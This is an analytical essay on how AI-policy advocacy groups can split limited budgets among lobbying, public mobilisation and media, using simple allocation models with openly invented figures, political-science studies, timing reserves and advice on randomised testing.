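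A group could instead ask candidates to pledge to support independent testing of frontier models. Americans for Tax Reform has persuaded most Republicans in Congress to pledge to oppose tax increases. Its pledge works because Republican primary voters care about taxes and may punish anyone who breaks it. However, few voters would yet punish a candidate for breaking a pledge on model testing.

In October, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A group with a few hundred supporters in a state couldn't make that threat credible, and might lose access to offices it offended. Pledges are generally too risky for charities, because publishing a list of who signed can look like an endorsement.

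A group that sends candidates a questionnaire can quote the winner's answers when it later lobbies them. If the work took one person a month, it would cost about $13,000 at the Center for AI Policy's cost per employee. In Revenue Ruling 78-248 (1978), the IRS allowed a charity to publish candidates' answers if it asked all of them about a wide range of issues and showed no preference. It ruled out a voter guide solely about land conservation, even though the guide didn't openly endorse anyone. An AI charity's own questionnaire could easily have the same problem, so it would be safer to suggest AI questions to an organisation that already publishes a broad guide, such as the League of Women Voters.

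A scorecard rates legislators on what they have done, so it needs votes that divide them. Congress has held few such votes on frontier AI. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium would give almost every senator the same mark, and the House never voted on the moratorium separately. For now, a group would have to score members on which bills they cosponsored and which letters they signed, which would at least reward the actions that lobbyists ask for.

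A charity can explain AI policy to voters, invite every candidate to a public forum or offer them all the same briefing, provided it treats the candidates evenly. Most new members of Congress won't have worked on AI law, so a group may get more from teaching them the subject than from trying to influence who wins. Briefing 40 new members would cost about $180,000 at the Center for AI Policy's average of roughly $4,500 a meeting. That is about 2% of what Leading the Future spent against Bores, though a briefing doesn't guarantee a member's support.

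### Help from larger allies

Friendly super PACs can help a small group by making lawmakers less afraid to work with it. The investor Jacob Eliosoff told Curi that he started giving to candidates because he feared a rich and ruthless opponent would stop politicians from speaking about AI. A legislator may be more willing to sponsor a bill if someone will pay to answer the attacks, even if advertising moves few votes.

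Large election funds could also take donations that small groups need. Guardrails Alliance's super PAC and 501(c)(4) had raised $11.7 million by October, enough to run the Center for AI Policy for seven years. But donors like Eliosoff were reacting to Leading the Future and might not otherwise have paid for lobbyists, so it is unclear how much small groups lost.

Dependence on an AI company is a more specific danger. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. This condition separates the company from individual campaigns, but a gift that pays for policy work can free other donors' money for candidates. Anthropic might also favour testing rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. A small group that took money from this network would find it harder to argue for a ban on superintelligence, or to convince a sceptical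 aide that its proposals weren't Anthropic's.

The association could be especially damaging with Republicans. Trump's allies have attacked both Anthropic and the safety advocates connected with effective altruism, according to Curi. The populist groups spent most of their money trying to defeat Republicans, and some Democrats were angry that Guardrails attacked members of their party too. A lobbyist seeking the Republican votes a Senate bill needs may have to explain that their group had no part in this spending. Explaining this is easier if the group publishes its donors and takes no money from AI companies or the super PACs. The group would still get most of the benefit of the election spending, because a lawmaker who no longer fears Leading the Future can work with any group, whoever funds it.

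## Models for dividing a limited budget

A budget of $1 million a year would pay for about six people at the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP) cost per employee. The standard rule for dividing a budget is that the last dollar spent on each channel should do equal good. If another $1,000 of lobbying would help a bill more than the last $1,000 of advertising did, the group should move money from advertising to lobbying until the last $1,000 spent on each helps equally.

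Shifting budget from one channel to another eventually stops helping because each channel has diminishing returns. Lobbyists brief the most interested offices first, and organisers start with the keenest volunteers. A channel's average results can therefore overstate what further spending would achieve. If a group's first 50 meetings won it most of its supporters, the next 50 may achieve less than a cheap round of emails.

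### Two ways the channels could combine

Nobody has measured these diminishing returns for AI advocacy, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose spending x dollars in a channel produces a × √x units of progress towards a law, where a is the channel's strength. Quadrupling the spending then doubles the progress. One more dollar adds a ÷ (2√x), which is equal across the channels when spending in each channel is proportional to its a².

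One model divides the budget in proportion to the square of each activity's strength. If direct lobbying has a strength of 3, public mobilisation 2 and media work 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1. Lobbying then gets nine times as much money as media, although it is only three times as strong. Lobbying's share is 9/14, or 64%, while mobilisation gets 29% and media 7%. Out of $1 million, that is about $643,000 for lobbying, $286,000 for mobilisation and $71,000 for media.

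This version adds up the progress from each channel, so money in one has no effect on what the others achieve. CAIP's experience suggests that they do affect one another. A common way to model this, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form, multiplies the channels together:

progress = lobbying^0.5 × mobilisation^0.3 × media^0.2

When the exponents add up to 1, as they do here, each activity's best share of the budget equals its exponent. The group should therefore spend 50% on lobbying, 30% on mobilisation and 20% on media.

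A group that doesn't know which version is closer to the truth can check how much it would lose by choosing the wrong one.

| Lobbying / mobilisation / media | Progress if channels add up | Progress if channels multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 64% / 29% / 7% | 100% of the best possible | 91% |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Equal thirds | 93% | 93% |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 80% | 0% |

The 50/30/20 split is the safer choice, since it loses only 2% if the channels are independent. Even equal thirds do fairly well. With these numbers, it makes little difference whether media gets 15% or 20%, but a group would lose much more by putting everything into one channel. Either split is easier for a 501(c)(4) to carry out than for a charity, because tax law limits charities' lobbying.

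### When to drop a channel

On these curves, even $5,000 buys some progress, but a channel usually needs at least one person to run it. If spending less than $150,000 in a channel achieves nothing, the $71,000 for media in the first split is wasted. The group could raise media to $150,000 and divide the rest nine to four between lobbying and mobilisation, which gives 3,711 units of progress. Dropping media gives 3,606, so a group with $1 million does better to keep it.

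With $500,000, the same group should drop media. Keeping all three channels would leave $200,000 for lobbying after minimum spending on mobilisation and media, and would produce 2,503 units. Spending $346,000 on lobbying and $154,000 on mobilisation would produce 2,550. Keeping media becomes worthwhile above a budget of about $573,000.

These results depend on the first $150,000 of spending producing progress. If that money all goes on recruitment, training and software, and only further spending produces progress, a small group should concentrate its budget much more.

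| Best number of channels | If the first $150,000 does useful work | If it only covers set-up |
|---|---|---|
| One | Under $300,000 | Under $637,500 |
| Two | $300,000 to about $573,000 | $637,500 to $2.4 million |
| Three | Above about $573,000 | Above $2.4 million |

In the version of the model with set-up costs, a group with a $1 million budget would achieve about 9% more by dropping media than by keeping all three channels. A group that already has a mailing list or a well-connected lobbyist has paid some of these costs, so it should be less likely to drop that channel than a new group would be to avoid it.

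The multiplying version leads to the opposite advice, because a group that puts no effort into one channel gets a total of zero. That is too extreme for a real group, since its lobbyists can use press coverage that other people obtained. But a group that drops a channel should still check that someone else is supplying it.

### Public campaigns as a signal

In *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) gave more weight to groups' need to demonstrate popular support as a reason for campaigning in public than earlier political scientists had, many of whom thought groups did so mainly for internal reasons, such as recruiting members. The book drew on interviews with more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers in Washington. Politicians may know from polls that most voters favour a policy without knowing how many would remember it on election day. A group that can get thousands of people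 to write or march gives them some evidence of that.

Public mobilisation works as a signal of support because a group with little support would find it hard to produce. In an earlier dissertation, Kollman compared the positions and tactics of more than 60 groups with opinion polls, and found that groups broadly in agreement with the public made more use of public campaigns. For an AI group, this favours mobilisation on popular demands such as safety testing, and private lobbying on demands that voters haven't yet considered.

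Kollman's formal model assumes that a campaign reveals an issue's salience but does not change it. Real campaigns can also raise salience, which matters for AI because most voters want it regulated but few treat it as a priority. A group that waits until voters care enough to send a strong signal may act too late, but one that mobilises early, for example with a rally of a few dozen people outside Congress, may show lawmakers how few people are willing to act.

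### Who will defend the bill

Kollman's work explains when to campaign in public, but not how public campaigns affect private lobbying. *Lobbying, Inside and Out* (Wolton, 2016) puts both in one model. A politician who wants reform chooses a bill anywhere from 0 (no change) to 1 (full reform). The bill passes unless an opposing group campaigns against it. If the group does, the politician can abandon the bill, in which case it fails, or defend it, which gives it some chance of passing. Help from a group that favours reform halves the politician's cost of defending the bill. The politician doesn't know how much a campaign would cost either group, but each group can use inside lobbying to signal its cost.

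This example uses invented numbers and assumes for simplicity that the politician does know each group's strength. A defended bill has a 60% chance of passing. The politician loses 0.5 by defending a bill alone or 0.25 by defending it with help, measured on the same scale as the bill's size. The opponent loses 0.15 by campaigning, so it won't fight a bill of size 0.15 or smaller.

Without help, full reform is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the politician, who does better by proposing a compromise of 0.15 that nobody fights. With help, full reform is worth 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the politician proposes it instead. In both cases, bills in between are worth less to the politician.

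The published version, *Lobbying, inside and out* (Wolton, 2021), reaches a similar general result. Spending on inside lobbying is associated with compromise and reflects the influence of groups defending the status quo, while outside lobbying is associated with comprehensive reform and reflects the power of groups that want change.

In the 2016 draft, the reform group that spends more on inside lobbying can also be the one with less influence. A strong group that reveals its strength gets a more ambitious bill, but then has to help pay for defending it. A weak group may spend on inside lobbying to "plead poverty". Wolton points out that of the 25 groups that members of Congress and their staff considered most powerful in 1999, only four were among the top 25 spenders on lobbying.

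The model suggests that a group asking a lawmaker to support a strict AI bill should be able to say who will help defend the lawmaker when the industry attacks. A small group can't pay for that defence itself, but it can recruit a union, a friendly super PAC or a few hundred constituents. If it has no such allies, it will probably do better asking for something modest enough that the industry won't fight it.

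However, the model assumes that the politician already wants reform, so it leaves out a large part of a small group's work. ControlAI, for example, spent much of its time explaining superintelligence to lawmakers who had barely heard of it. The model also assumes that private lobbying conveys only a group's strength, not useful information or draft text.

### Whether mixing the channels helps

If the channels are substitutes, a group can concentrate on the one it does best. If they are complements, work in one makes work in another more valuable, so neglecting one does more harm.

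The most direct evidence comes from *Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018), which analysed media coverage of 78 European Union policy proposals and drew on interviews with more than 200 people who had worked on them. Outside lobbying led to success when the lobbyist's position had popular support in media debates and when the lobbyist was working in a coalition. It was not inherently more or less successful than inside lobbying.

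This supports the idea that the tactics complement each other, but not necessarily within one organisation. If public campaigning works better alongside allies, a group that organises the public can work with a group that lobbies, and neither has to do both. The finding also comes from comparing campaigns that groups chose for themselves. Lobbyists may go public when they already expect to win, and allies may join for the same reason, so favourable circumstances may explain some of the success attributed to the tactics.

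Other studies show what groups choose, which is weaker evidence of what works. In *Gaining access or going public?*, Dür and Mateo (2013) surveyed national associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain. A group's type (business association, professional association or citizen group) strongly influenced whether it sought access to policymakers or went public, and the differences were largest among groups with plenty of money. This pattern fits the idea that the channels are substitutes and each type of group uses the one that suits it, but it would also appear if groups copied others like themselves.

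Antoine argues in *Lobbying global venues* that groups invest in both inside and outside lobbying when a policy is complex and they have more resources. Frontier AI is complex. Richer groups would have less reason to use both channels if the two were close substitutes, so this pattern offers some evidence that they are complements. But the same pattern would appear if both channels had high set-up costs that only richer groups could pay, as in the $150,000 example.

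A group's own needs can also affect the mix. In *Advocacy Strategies in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg attribute nonprofits' mix of inside and outside strategies partly to their organisational goals. A group that depends on small donors may run a public campaign to keep them interested even when quiet lobbying would do more to shape the bill. Beyers (2004) found that institutions also had a significant effect on whether and how European associations combined the two approaches, so a mix that works in the UK Parliament may not suit California's legislature.

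*Beyond the inside-outside divide* notes that researchers also struggle to measure mixtures. Together, the studies give a small group some reason to prefer the 50/30/20 split to the 64/29/7 one, but they can't provide values for the exponents. They give much less support for working alone in a single channel.

### Spending at the right time

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed federal officials and others involved in American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that get officials' attention, policy proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the streams come together. Kingdon called these moments policy windows and found that they usually close quickly.

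The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 drew attention to AI hacking almost at once. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing the government to evaluate the hacking abilities of frontier models before release, with up to 30 days of early access. A group that started drafting a proposal in April had about two months to finish it and find an official who would read it.

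Founders Pledge, a charity that makes grants in this field, reports in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that dozens of AI safety and governance organisations were each following the news, deciding whether to engage and writing their own response. It says this led to duplicated effort, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. It gave the Berlin nonprofit Future Matters $301,600 to run standing coordination groups for about 130 organisations, roughly $2,300 each. That would be cheap if it saved each organisation even a week of one employee's time, but Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant and has not yet reported results.

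Preparation takes little work compared with a campaign, and it helped the sponsors of California's SB 53. One person might need a month to write bill text, list possible sponsors and draft an op-ed. A draft can go out of date, and a group that prepares for the wrong crisis may have to start again.

A group can also use the square-root rule to estimate how much money to hold back. Suppose money is three times as effective during a window as in ordinary times, and the chance of a window this year is one in five. The expected strength of the reserve is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, against 1 for ordinary spending. The squares are 0.36 and 1, so the group should keep about 26% of its budget in reserve. If the chance rises to one in three, it should keep half. These figures assume that unspent money is worthless at the end of the year. If the group can carry it over, it should save more.

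A reserve is more useful for some channels than for others. A group can buy advertising or hire a lobbying firm within days, but it needs longer to earn an aide's trust or build a list of people willing to phone their senator. Gates thinks the opportunity to slow AI down will probably be short. If so, donors who want mobilisation during the next crisis have to pay for it beforehand.

A group working on one bill can change how it divides its budget as the bill advances. Wolton cites earlier research in which lobbyists and members of Congress said that inside lobbying did more to shape a bill's content and outside lobbying did more to get it passed. Pakull et al., in a survey of interest groups in the EU, cite earlier work that found lobbying more effective at the start of policymaking than later.

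A $1 million group following the 50/30/20 split could therefore plan its year like this:

| Channel | First six months: sponsor and drafting | Last six months: votes and signature | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying | $350,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Public mobilisation | $50,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Media work | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Salaries make this harder, since a group can't hire four lobbyists in January and turn two of them into organisers in July. It could use temporary contracts for part of the work or hire people who can do more than one job. If the bill gets stuck in committee, as most do, the group should delay the second half of the plan. Formal models of timing still offer limited help with these decisions. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) models lobbying as costly messages that groups spread over time with limited resources, but it covers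 only the effect on public opinion, not the policy decision itself.

### One group and the whole field

A group's best split depends on how other groups spend their money. If the whole field has $14 million, and lobbying, mobilisation and media have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the ideal division is $9 million for lobbying, $4 million for mobilisation and $1 million for media. If other groups already spend $10 million on lobbying, $2 million on mobilisation and $1 million on media, a new group with $1 million should put all of it into mobilisation, even though lobbying is the stronger channel. Green-Lowe uses the same reasoning to argue for moving people from research to advocacy.

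Specialisation also saves on set-up costs. Suppose ten groups have $1 million each and every channel costs $150,000 to set up. If each group runs all three channels, together they spend $4.5 million on set-up and have $5.5 million left for the work. If five specialise in lobbying, three in mobilisation and two in media, they spend only $1.5 million on set-up and have $8.5 million left. Between them they keep the 50/30/20 split and have 55% more to spend on the work.

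They would lose some of that gain through poor coordination. A lobbyist who needs 50 calls to a committee chair by Thursday can ask a colleague, but another organisation may have its own plans that week or want a stronger bill. A group that specialises should get agreement on such requests before it needs them. The Future Matters groups could make this easier.

Funders are better placed than any one group to decide how effort is divided overall, and they can take more risk. A group with a 20% chance of success will probably fail, but a donor who funds ten such groups has an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, if their results are independent. In practice the results are linked, because the same election or veto could defeat all ten. Backing several lobbying groups in Washington spreads the risk less than backing one there, another in Westminster and a third in state capitals.

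The source of funding can matter as much as the channel it supports. Coefficient Giving thinks many of the most promising AI policy groups need a more diverse set of funders, and that money is less interchangeable in policy work than elsewhere. For example, it says some conservative groups could do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. A smaller donor could therefore do more good by funding such a group than by adding to a larger funder's grants, even if the channel already looks well funded.

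The field's interests can also conflict with a group's. Ten groups might each want their own newsletter and annual reception in Congress, because these help them raise money, but aides with half an hour a year for AI would be better off with one of each. A funder can easily ask grantees who else is doing the same work, though groups competing for its money have reason to understate the overlap.

### Testing the split

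A group can replace some of the invented numbers with its own by choosing at random which offices or districts get an extra briefing, email or advertisement. Randomising is free. If a few lawmakers, such as the committee chair, are too important to leave to chance, the group can contact them as usual and randomise only the others.

The number of offices a group needs to compare two versions of a meeting request depends mainly on how much their success rates differ. A common approximation for the number needed for each version is 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. This gives the group an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size by the usual statistical standard. If one version succeeds 10% of the time and the other 20%, p is 0.15 and d is 0.1, so the group needs 204 offices for each version.

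| What the group compares | Difference it wants to detect | Total needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two email appeals to supporters | 3.7% or 8.9% respond | About 700 subscribers |
| Two email appeals to supporters | 3.7% or 4.7% respond | About 12,900 subscribers |
| Two ways of requesting a meeting | 10% or 20% agree | About 410 offices |
| Lobbying or no lobbying on a bill | 50% or 70% support it | About 190 legislators |
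| Lobbying or no lobbying on a bill | 50% or 60% support it | About 790 legislators |
| Advertising or none in a district | 13 or 16 letters to Congress | About 230 districts |

The first row uses the response rates from Hahrie Han's experiment with a healthcare group. The advertising row uses a slightly different formula and assumes that the number of letters typically varies by about eight from one district to another.

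A group with a few thousand subscribers can easily test its emails, and the 435 offices in the House of Representatives are just enough to test meeting requests. Effects on votes are much harder to test. Even an experiment on all 535 members of Congress couldn't reliably detect that lobbying had raised support from 50% to 60%. Matching legislators by party and past votes before randomising reduces the number needed, by half if those facts predict half of the variation in support.

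When a group runs advertisements across whole districts, it can learn more about their effect by surveying more districts than by interviewing more people in each one. People in the same district tend to have similar views and see the same local news, so their answers overlap. If 2% of the variation in opinion is between districts, 2,000 answers from 20 districts, with 100 people surveyed in each, contain about as much information as 670 answers from people chosen independently.

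To apply the marginal rule, a group also needs to know what the next dollar will do, but most experiments compare some lobbying with none. It can find out by giving some offices one briefing and others two, or by sending some supporters an extra appeal, and then working out the cost of each additional meeting, letter or cosponsor. Comparing channels still takes judgement, because a meeting and a letter aren't worth the same.

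If a briefed legislator persuades a colleague in a test's comparison group, the briefing will look less effective than it was. Assigning legislators who share an office to the same group reduces this spillover but leaves fewer independent units.

To find out whether two channels are complements, a group would have to randomly assign some legislators to get briefings, some to get constituents' calls, some both and some neither. The channels are complements if using both raises support by more than the sum of their separate effects. Detecting an extra 20 points of support beyond that sum takes about 800 legislators, four times as many as detecting a 20-point effect of briefings alone. No US legislature has that many members, but the states have nearly 7,400 legislators between them. Groups already working on similar bills in several states could combine their results if they agreed to randomise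 in the same way and a funder paid someone to keep the records.
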